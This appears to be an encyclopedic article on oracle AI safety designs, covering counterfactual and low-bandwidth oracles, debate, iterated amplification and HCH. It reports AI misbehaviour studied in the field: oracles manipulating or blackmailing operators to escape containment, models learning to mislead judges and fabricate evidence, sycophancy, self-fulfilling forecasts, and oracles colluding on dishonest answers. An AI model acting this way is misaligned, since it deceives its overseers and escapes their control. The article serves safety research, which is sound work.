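# Oracle AI with recursion and debate: designs meant to reward good answers rather than approved ones

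## Oracles, approval and the quality of an answer

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions, so its answers have an effect only when people read them and act on them. A chatbot with no access to tools, files or the web comes close. An oracle could give people the knowledge of a very capable system without giving that system any power of its own. But developers often train such systems on whether people approve of the answers, and people may approve of a bad answer. To address this, researchers have proposed rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, letting it put subquestions to copies of itself, having two oracles argue before a judge, or asking for the belief that would survive further argument.

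The original motive for oracle AI was containment. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the worry that a future AI might have goals that conflict with its makers' and be too intelligent for them to control directly. One response is to put it in a box with a single output channel, so that people make every decision about how to use its answers.

The oracle's answers are still a risk, because a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might talk its operators into giving it more control, by bribery, blackmail or a show of benevolence, or give advice whose consequences slowly lead to its release. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the oracle picks one output from a list. At least one output eventually sets it free, and freedom brings the highest reward available, so any competent reward-maximiser picks such an output. They admit that nobody knows how easy people are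 to manipulate through answers, but they assume the worst because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one.

Even an oracle with no plan to escape may favor answers people approve of over good ones if its reward depends on how people react. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention news aggregators that feed readers stories confirming what they already think, which can result from the same kind of reward.

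### What an answer can earn reward for

A reward is a numerical score given to an answer, and reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model gets better at whatever the ratings measure, so what it learns depends heavily on where the ratings come from.

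An oracle might be asked whether a new drug will help a certain group of patients. A doctor with ten minutes to spare could read its answer and say whether it looks right. Someone could run the trial and score the answer against the results. Or a panel of specialists with a month and the full patient records could give their opinion of the answer.

The doctor stands for the judge, the person or weaker model that reads answers and gives the verdict on which reward depends. Approval is the judge's rating, which reflects only what the judge can see and check at the time. Quality is how correct and useful the answer actually is, whether or not the judge can tell.

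Scoring against the trial gets closest to quality, but it works only for questions whose answers are eventually tested, and someone has to arrange the test. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the answer to one such question is informative only if someone really would test the treatment. The specialists can judge answers to more questions, including ones that no trial will ever settle, but they can be wrong, and they cost too much to rate as many answers as training requires. So developers often fall back on approval, and usually on a cheaper approximation of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect some human ratings, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as scores.

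### When approval and quality come apart

In an invented example, an oracle can give one of two answers to a question. The first is correct but a little dry, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The second is flawed but persuasive, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the correct answer earns 0.90 on average and the flawed one earns 0.95, so training on acceptance favours the flawed answer.

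How much it favours the flawed one depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealisation of the process: the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures the optimisation pressure. Suppose that the model in the invented example starts out giving the correct answer 80% of the time. The formula then yields these values:

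| Pressure (β) | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 80% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 71% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 25% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 94.9% |

Anyone who watches only the right-hand column sees a model that keeps improving.

The judge in this example might reject almost every other flawed answer. But training moves the model toward whichever answers score best, so if the judge scores one persuasive kind of flawed answer highest, the model will end up producing that kind. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that rare falsehoods with extremely high reward can reverse the effect of training under strong optimization pressure, even when true answers get higher reward on average. If the judge instead accepted the correct answer 95% of the time and the flawed one 90%, the same training would move the model toward the correct answer. The judge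 therefore has to rank the highest-scoring answers correctly.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal, without getting better at the intended task. When the signal is a judge's verdict, the narrower term is judge hacking.

### Evidence from trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this with human judges. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, and they measured correctness, human approval and the training reward separately. For the passages, a panel of untimed readers had already settled the right answers, so a correct answer there is one that agrees with a better-informed judge. The experiment's judges had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece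 of one) and ten minutes for a program.

Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across set-ups but barely changed correctness. The judges also got worse at catching mistakes. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed the few tests a judge would think to write.

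This would come close to demonstrating the invented example if the set-up were sound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training run cut the stories off so early that, in roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right and cannot lose reward for being wrong, so about all it can learn is to sound good. When they repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model and the full stories, reward and accuracy rose together, accuracy from 49% to 72%.

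Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check everything either. That is true of many real evaluators, but the paper did not mention this choice, which changes what the experiment is evidence for. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study and tested only one of the three set-ups. They also found that the newer model, given the cut stories again, hardly learned anything but did not get worse as its reward rose, so a judge with too little information is not enough to produce the original result. The effect sizes that Wen and colleagues report are therefore not a good guide to ordinary training. The comparison does support a narrower claim that is more useful for oracles, that training on approval produced very different results when the model and its judge had the material needed to tell right from wrong.

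Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models, given uncut text, favor sycophantic replies, which agree with users even when they are mistaken. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The researchers then sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more replies, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

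Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because such raters reward agreement with their own mistakes. Thumbs-up buttons in chat products collect ratings this way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, trained partly on such ratings, because it was too sycophantic.

On April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and said other changes,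 such as fresher data, may have contributed.

The review before launch is the part of the story that matters most for oracles. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' reactions were positive. The user trial measured approval, as the training had, so it could miss the same problems.

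OpenAI has since measured sycophancy directly, and in training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it used sycophancy scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the latest GPT-4o at 0.145 on OpenAI's sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better, and the two main GPT-5 models at 0.052 and 0.040. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophantic replies from the faster of the two were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These large drops suggest that developers can reduce a known bias once they decide to penalise it. However, the figures are OpenAI's own, and it had just trained the model to score well on this quality. Such training also doesn't target flaws that nobody has thought to score.

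Users, meanwhile, still tend to prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of cases where people had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and the community had said yes. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic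 model more.

A quarrel between friends has no answer key, so the quality of a reply is harder to judge here than in a reading test, and a Reddit vote doesn't settle whether someone behaved well. Still, if users' ratings were the reward, they would favour the replies that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise.

### Games, and two ways to close the gap

Several of the proposed designs add a second model to find faults in the first model's answers. This turns training into a game, and the reader needs only two terms from game theory to follow the arguments about it.

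*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between two players, a solver and a critic. The solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether it is correct. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Subtracting a half from each reward makes them add up to zero, as in a zero-sum game, without changing what either player should do.

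An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In the invented example, a critic that always raises the best objection it can find might cut the judge's acceptance of the flawed answer from 95% to 40%, and of the correct answer from 90% to 80%. The oracle would then earn 0.80 for the correct answer and 0.40 for the flawed one, so it would do best by giving the correct answer. Against that answer, the critic would earn 0.20 by objecting and 0.10 by keeping quiet. Neither would gain by switching, so giving the correct answer and objecting to it form an equilibrium. This doesn't show that training would lead the two models to it.

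A design can close the gap between approval and quality in two ways. The first is to make the reward independent of the reader's reaction, so that the oracle gains nothing by making a flaw persuasive. The counterfactual oracle, for example, earns reward only on random occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic scorer compares the answer with what later happened. The second is to keep the judge but add help from a critic, an opposing debater or further copies of the oracle, so that flawed answers score worse than correct ones. Making the judge more suspicious is not enough. If the critic in the invented example could also reduce the judge's acceptance of the correct answer to 30%, the oracle would again earn more on average by giving the flawed answer, which the judge accepts 40% of the time.

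## Oracles designed not to influence the reader

Even when an automatic scorer compares an oracle's answers with what later happens, the oracle may be able to raise its score by influencing its readers. People act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast come true. This problem doesn't arise for questions about the past, such as last month's sales figures, because an answer can't change what has already happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts.

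### How rewarding accuracy can cause a bank run

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely depositors are to rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month, and publishes the answer. If the published figure is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or higher, they panic and the probability is 0.98. Two forecasts, 0.05 and 0.98, are self-consistent, meaning that they are still right after people have read them.

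Now score the oracle by squared error. If it announces p, the error is (1 − p)² when there is a run and p² when there isn't. At a self-consistent forecast the run happens with probability p, so the expected error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This comes to 0.0475 for the forecast of 0.05 and 0.0196 for the forecast of 0.98, and no other forecast does better than 0.98. An oracle that minimises its expected error therefore announces 0.98 and causes the run, because depositors are easier to predict when they panic than when they are calm. Its forecast is perfectly accurate, since the run has a 98% chance once the forecast is published.

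Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that when forecasts affect outcomes, ordinary scoring rules reward a predictor for pushing those outcomes toward extremes. More predictable outcomes could easily be worse, and Hudson lists inflation, crime and healthcare as areas where this might do harm.

### The counterfactual oracle

People ask the counterfactual oracle about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it produces an answer, o. A random device then triggers an erasure event with a small probability.

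Usually there is no erasure event. The operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer. If there is an erasure event, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known, compares it with o and pays the oracle accordingly. The reward is

R' = I_E × R,

where I_E is 1 on an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and R is the score for accuracy.

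R has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of F. Negative squared error, −(F − o)², is an example. If the oracle assigns equal probability to profits of 4 and 8, reporting 6 gives an expected squared error of 4, while reporting 4 or 8 gives one of 8. A rule that rewarded only exact predictions would make the oracle report 4 or 8 instead.

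More generally, any strictly convex, differentiable function g yields a proper scoring rule, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). This is the height, at F, of the tangent to g at o. The expected score is therefore the tangent's height at the expected value of F. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve except where it touches, so this height is greatest when o equals the expected value, and the oracle does best by reporting that value.

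The oracle's expected reward is thus the probability of an erasure event multiplied by its expected score in that event, and readers' reactions don't affect it. When nobody reads o, o cannot affect F, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o. Suppose that a run on the bank also has a probability of 0.05 if the regulator publishes nothing. In an erasure event, a forecast of 0.98 would have an expected squared error of about 0.91, against 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05, so the counterfactual oracle answers 0.05. It also gains nothing by persuading readers to let it out of the box, because its episode has ended with zero reward before anyone sees the message. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) show the same thing in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, using a diagram that contains the actual world and a copy of it in which nobody reads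 the answer. The reward depends only on the copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, each company earns a fixed amount. If people read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erasure events but not on the forecasts that people read. For example, the network forecasts 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. When people read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training doesn't reward the network for finding it.

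The network also learned only from erasure events. If one answer in a hundred is erased, an oracle has to answer a hundred questions for each one it learns from, and the operators lose an answer they may have wanted. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a variant that erases nothing. The oracle works out which answer would score best in an imagined world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. It therefore has to predict how people respond to a blank screen without ever having observed this, whereas real erasures would provide those observations. Holtman suggests that the oracle could learn partly from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would have been as uninformative about the current question as a blank screen.

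### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The operators write a list of allowed answers in advance and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list could include every message below a certain length, if the operators can estimate how long a message must be to be dangerous. The oracle picks an answer, people act on it, and the reward depends on what happens next.

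For this to be safe, the oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers. Using several oracles creates the same risk. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer (one of 1,024 possibilities). They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can't, each oracle may supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

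*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) announced a public competition for good questions to put to these oracles, and it shows how each design might help a funder choose among a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, A. The funder picks another team, B, at random for comparison, supports both for a year, and rewards the oracle if A seems to have done better. To get similar advice from a counterfactual oracle, the funder commits to picking both teams at random if the answer is erased, and asks which team would most consistently beat the others.

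Armstrong and O'Rourke say the funder's verdict at the end of the year can be entirely subjective. This makes the method widely applicable, but it also makes the reward depend on approval again. A funder who has seen a year of work is better informed than one who has read a proposal. Even so, a team that writes impressive reports could still win the funder's approval, and the oracle would be rewarded for naming that team.

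Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't prevent the bank run. An oracle that can answer only "run" or "no run", and gets a reward of 1 for being right, will be right 98% of the time if it says "run" and 95% of the time if it says "no run". It therefore says "run", and that single bit is enough to start the panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this, and call such questions the worst ones to ask. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

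### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer, which is an obvious drawback for a user who has just read it. For many questions this hardly matters, since a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. For warnings it may even be what people want. Holtman points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes for predictions that will turn out false because people acted on them. A prediction that a bridge will probably collapse if nobody hears the warning gives engineers the information they need.

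The complaint is stronger when people want to know what will happen after they respond. There is also a problem if people ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle will then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which may be manipulative or self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure.

Another objection is that the oracle may still have reasons to manipulate. The argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer, which is plausible when the scorer looks up a share price but much less so when it must compare two pieces of writing. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed using a machine-learning model to measure how similar the oracle's text was to text that people later wrote, and noted that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model, which would be a form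 of judge hacking. The argument also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that also optimized future scores might use the answers people do read to make later questions easier.

An oracle with no bad motives could still pass on a manipulative message. Another entrant suggested promising that, if the oracle stays silent, people will spend a week learning what they can and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message. But the entrant also saw that a hostile AI that took control during the silent week could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver it. With a chain of such oracles, a message could travel back from much further in the future. Other participants helped work out a partial fix, in which people stop using oracles for the period the erased question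 covers. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that took control within that period could still write the message.

A third problem is that training may not determine which kind of oracle results. One model might predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer, while another looks for the forecast most likely to come true once people have read it. Both would give the same chance of rain tomorrow. If all the training questions are like that, both models earn the same reward, and developers can't tell which one they have. Erasure events on questions like the bank run would separate them, with an expected error of 0.0475 for the first and about 0.91 for the second. So training has to include self-affecting questions with real erasure events, and even then developers learn only how the model behaves on questions like those.

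Ordinary training usually fits a model to known outcomes and never calculates how a forecast affects the world, but Hudson lists several ways the second model could still arise without anyone intending it. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers might repeatedly keep whichever models score best, or companies whose predictors look most accurate might outcompete the rest.

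### Forecasts that allow for being read

In 2026 several researchers working on AI systems that only predict took up the complaint about unread answers. They started from Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that if training never rewards the model for the consequences of its outputs, the model has no incentive to adjust its predictions to bring those consequences about. But a Predictor that did not account for its own influence on public events would predict them wrongly.

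Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose asking the model during training how likely an event would be if the model answered q, for many values of q. About the bank, the model should reply 0.05 for every q below 0.3 and 0.98 for every other q. This way, the model describes the effect of each possible announcement without choosing one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring these replies are accurate is an open problem. It is hard because only the figure that someone publishes has an outcome to check against.

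Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the idea a mathematical form. They treat a published forecast as an intervention, something set from outside that can change later events but provides no evidence about earlier ones. In their notation a published forecast q for an event y, given background information x, should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

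where Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the figure that people see. In words, q must still be the Predictor's estimate after it takes into account that q has been announced. For the bank, both 0.05 and 0.98 pass. A separate program, the scaffold, chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, and a rule that favours the safer forecast would choose 0.05. If no figure passes, the scaffold can pick one that comes close.

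This moves the choice out of the trained model and into a rule that people can read. Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on their accuracy after deployment, which would close one of the routes on Hudson's list. But their argument is theoretical, and the scaffold's rule still determines whether the bank has a run.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to leaving any such choice open. He also objects to asking what would happen if the answer were deleted, because that premise is false once the person who asked has read the answer. This second objection applies to Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle. Heitzig attributes the idea of asking only counterfactual questions to Fornasiere and colleagues, among others, but the objection mostly doesn't apply to their oracle, because their training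 question assumes that the model gives the answer q, not that the answer is deleted.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. Whichever figure the oracle picks, it decides something about her future on grounds that the question didn't supply. Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities. Write f(C) for the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) for the probability if it announces nothing. The oracle must report the smallest set C such that

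C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A reader may narrow the answer down to any part C′ of the set and act on that part. The equation requires the resulting probability to be in the set again, and it allows no probability that couldn't arise this way. Heitzig uses a theorem about ordered sets, due to Knaster and Tarski, to prove that there is always a smallest such set and that it is never empty. To build it, start with f(∅), add the probabilities that result from announcing any part of what is already there, and repeat. (In some cases this takes infinitely many steps, so he also gives a version with rounding that always finishes.)

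For the bank, the construction stops at once. Announcing nothing gives 0.05, and so does announcing 0.05, so the answer is 0.05, the same as the counterfactual oracle's. In Heitzig's numerical version of the start-up case, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle announces nothing, and the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some scattered points above that. The set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because repeatedly revising the forecast from 0.4 leads down to 0.1. A variant that must include every self-consistent figure reports everything from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which of the two is better, so people still have to choose, but they do so in advance and for all questions at once. The method also requires knowing how people would respond to sets that nobody has ever announced, which he lists as an open question.

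Sometimes no single probability can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above one half. Distancing keeps cases low, and without it they soar, so any single forecast will be wrong. Heitzig's set would have to contain both 0 and 1, which is true but of little use to the government. It would be much more useful to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. Announcing these conditional forecasts doesn't affect whether they are correct, because each one already specifies the government's response.

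Hudson observes that an oracle making conditional forecasts can still influence which action people take, by misreporting some of the forecasts. If it falsely says that distancing would fail, the government may not try it, and then nobody finds out that the forecast was false. As a remedy, Hudson proposes having two predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that neither gains an advantage over the other by making the world easier to predict.

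### What the contest entries asked oracles to predict

Armstrong's contest offered $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for other interesting ideas. After seeing early entries, he added a rule that anyone who wanted to run several oracles on the same problem had to justify it. One proposal was to ask several independent oracles the same question and compare their answers. If three oracles are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand.

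The objection is that oracles may also agree on dishonest answers. Three oracles that minimise squared error would each announce 0.98 for the bank run without communicating, because they all face the same incentive. Oracles trained on the same data or the same kind of approval would probably also share many errors. Agreement is therefore poor evidence against mistakes that training rewards, though it is good evidence against random ones.

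The best entries for the counterfactual oracle would have it predict the results of difficult human work, so that people could have them without waiting. Armstrong gave the counterfactual oracle prize to Wei Dai for suggestions of this kind. One entry was to predict which posts would get the most votes on a forum for AI alignment research over some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. In an erasure event, the scorer would compare the prediction with the posts that people wrote and voted for.

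Such an oracle gains nothing by flattering its readers, but its answers are only as good as the posts and votes it predicts. Suppose a person working alone gets a question right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. An oracle rewarded for matching the person's answer will give the mistaken answer every time. It maximizes its reward without manipulating anyone, but it is less reliable than the person it imitates. If more time raised the person's accuracy to 60%, the oracle would always give the correct answer.

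So it is worth putting a lot of effort into the judgment that the oracle has to predict. Erasure events make this more practical, because people need to produce that judgment only when one occurs. If one question in a thousand leads to an erasure event, specialists may be able to work for a month on each of those questions. Some questions would be too hard even for specialists, so Evan Hubinger's entry lets the person consult the oracle on subquestions while working out the answer.

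## Oracles that consult copies of themselves

In Hubinger's entry to *Contest*, an erasure event sends the question to a person. The person can't see the oracle's answer, but may put any other question to the oracle while working out an answer of their own. An automatic scorer then measures how far apart the two answers are. Write M for the oracle, M(Q) for its answer to question Q, H(Q|M) for the answer the person reaches with the oracle's help, and d for the distance between two pieces of text. The oracle's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

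L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q)).

If a subquestion also triggers an erasure event, another person works on it under the same rules. Otherwise, the person who asked it gets the oracle's answer.

Under this rule, the person whose work sets the reward never reads the answer that earns it. In the earlier example, a judge accepts a flawed but persuasive answer more often than the correct one. Suppose that people who work out the question themselves reach the correct answer 85% of the time and that flawed answer 3% of the time. An oracle rewarded for matching their answer should then give the correct one, because persuasiveness does not affect its reward. But this protects only the answer to Q, since the person does read the oracle's answers to the subquestions. Much of the argument about Hubinger's entry was about those answers.

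### How the target rises above the unaided person

An oracle that matches a person working alone has that person's limits. Letting the person consult the oracle lifts those limits a little at a time. In one example, a table maps each number from 1 to 64 to another number in the same range. The task is to find the number reached by starting at 5 and following the table 32 times, but each person has time for only two lookups.

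People can answer two-step questions alone, and a model trained on their answers learns to do the same. To answer a four-step question that starts at 5, someone asks the model where 5 leads after two steps, gets 23, and then asks where 23 leads after two steps. Once the model has learned to answer four-step questions itself, people can use it to answer eight-step questions, and repeating the process extends this to 16 steps and then 32. After five rounds, the model can answer a 32-step question that none of these people could have answered alone, even though no one had to do more than combine two replies.

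Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a training method called iterated amplification on this puzzle and four others in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They write Amplify^H(X) for a person H working with several copies of a model X. The person splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers. X then learns to predict the final answer without going through these steps. To save the person's time, the researchers also train a second model to imitate the person's part and use it to produce the training examples.

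At first X answers at random, so the person has to rely on their own knowledge. As X improves, the person can put together better answers from its replies, so X is always learning from answers slightly better than its own. The trained model may use a quite different method from the person's, because the splitting is only a way to produce training examples.

The method solved all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, and with about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, while amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 requests to the expert that split the questions. The results are decent evidence that training can stay stable while the model's targets keep changing. However, the expert was a short program written for each puzzle, so the tests don't show whether people can split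 real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

Hubinger later described a version without erasure events, called imitative amplification, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). It repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to M.

### Humans consulting HCH

If training succeeded completely, the loss would be zero on every question, and

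M(Q) = H(Q|M) for every Q.

A model like this is a fixed point, meaning that replacing it with a perfect imitation of the person who consults it would change nothing. It answers as a person would after consulting a model that answers as a person would after consulting a model, and so on. Christiano named this ideal in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), where HCH stands for the title itself. He called it the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but admitted it had plenty of problems.

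No one knows how good its answers would be. One commenter asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that they could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass along pointers to material, and added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. Everyone in the tree starts fresh, so whatever one person discovers has to fit into an answer that the next person can understand and use the same day.

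Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives an idealised answer. Assume that a person can carry out any calculation whose length is a polynomial in the length n of the question, such as n² or n³ steps. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that a perfect imitation of such a person can do no more than the person. But its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves that a tree of such people can solve every problem in the class EXP, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. (Weak HCH is the plain version described above.)

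To see roughly why this is possible, imagine a computer that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Someone is asked what one of its memory cells holds at the end. They ask what that cell and its neighbours held one step earlier, then apply the computer's rule to the answers. Each person handles only a few symbols. But the chain of questions is as long as the calculation, which for n = 40 is over a trillion steps, and a single wrong answer could make the final one wrong. The proofs assume a perfect model, so they show that the target for training can be very high, not that training would get close to it.

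The target also has to be well defined, and it may not be. If everyone passes the question on to the next copy, nobody ever answers it. People can prevent this by answering simple questions themselves and consulting the model only on questions that are smaller in some agreed sense. There is then exactly one fixed point, because the answers to the smallest questions don't depend on the model, those answers determine the answers to slightly larger questions, and so on.

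Without such a rule, there can be many fixed points. Suppose a person who is asked "Is this bank sound?" asks the model "Would depositors be right to trust this bank?" and passes on the reply. A person who is asked the second question asks the model the first, and also passes on the reply. The loss is then zero whether the model answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and said that designers would have to rule out the bad ones rather than trust the method to avoid them.

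This weakens a common argument for the design, which is that imitative amplification is probably outer aligned at optimum because it emulates HCH. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* discusses Hubinger's definition of the term, under which a loss function qualifies if all the models that perform optimally under it are aligned with people's goals. A single brainwashing answer with zero loss is therefore enough to fail the definition. The argument works only if the design includes the rule about smaller questions and HCH itself gives good answers.

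### A committee whose advice the oracle predicts

Wei Dai's most ambitious entry replaces the single person with a committee. The oracle predicts what the committee would recommend doing next, and the operators do it. The recommendation can be to ask the oracle another question, so the committee can work through a decision in stages.

For example, the committee might first recommend asking what would happen after each of several possible actions. If the answer about an action is erased, people take that action and the committee describes the consequences. Wei Dai thought it might be better for the committee to score them instead. The oracle is then asked what the committee would recommend if it knew all these predictions. Wei Dai observed that this is a kind of quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the better options instead of searching for the most extreme one. The committee could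 also choose to run Hubinger's scheme, if that works.

The predicted committee can consider much more than a real one could in a single meeting, but the design has two drawbacks. Wei Dai's system carries out its own predictions, which makes it faster than an oracle whose answers go to a human reader but also removes the person who might refuse to act. And because people must try the action if an erasure event occurs, the committee can safely ask only about actions it would be willing to see taken, which are not always the ones it most needs a forecast for.

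### What has to be true for the answers to be good

Hubinger was modest about his own entry. He thought the loss had a good chance of rewarding the right behaviour, but said that the design doesn't actually work, because nothing guarantees that training will produce a model that pursues this loss. For the oracle's answers to be good as well as safe, four premises have to hold:

1. People can split hard questions into parts that they can handle.
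2. Errors in the parts don't pile up.
3. The distance measure tracks quality, so an answer that scores as close to the person's is about as good.
4. The oracle optimises each answer only for that answer's own score.

### Splitting hard questions

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. People's quick judgments may be poor, and data on how such systems perform take about ten years to arrive. A person could instead ask copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. These questions break down further, into ones as specific as how long passengers would wait. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, and the hope is that the model learns these along with the facts.

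They argue that the premise is modest. The person and ten copies only have to do slightly better than one copy, because even a small improvement is enough to train toward. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies trained only to answer the question they are given should not have. The absence of office politics, though, depends on the fourth premise.

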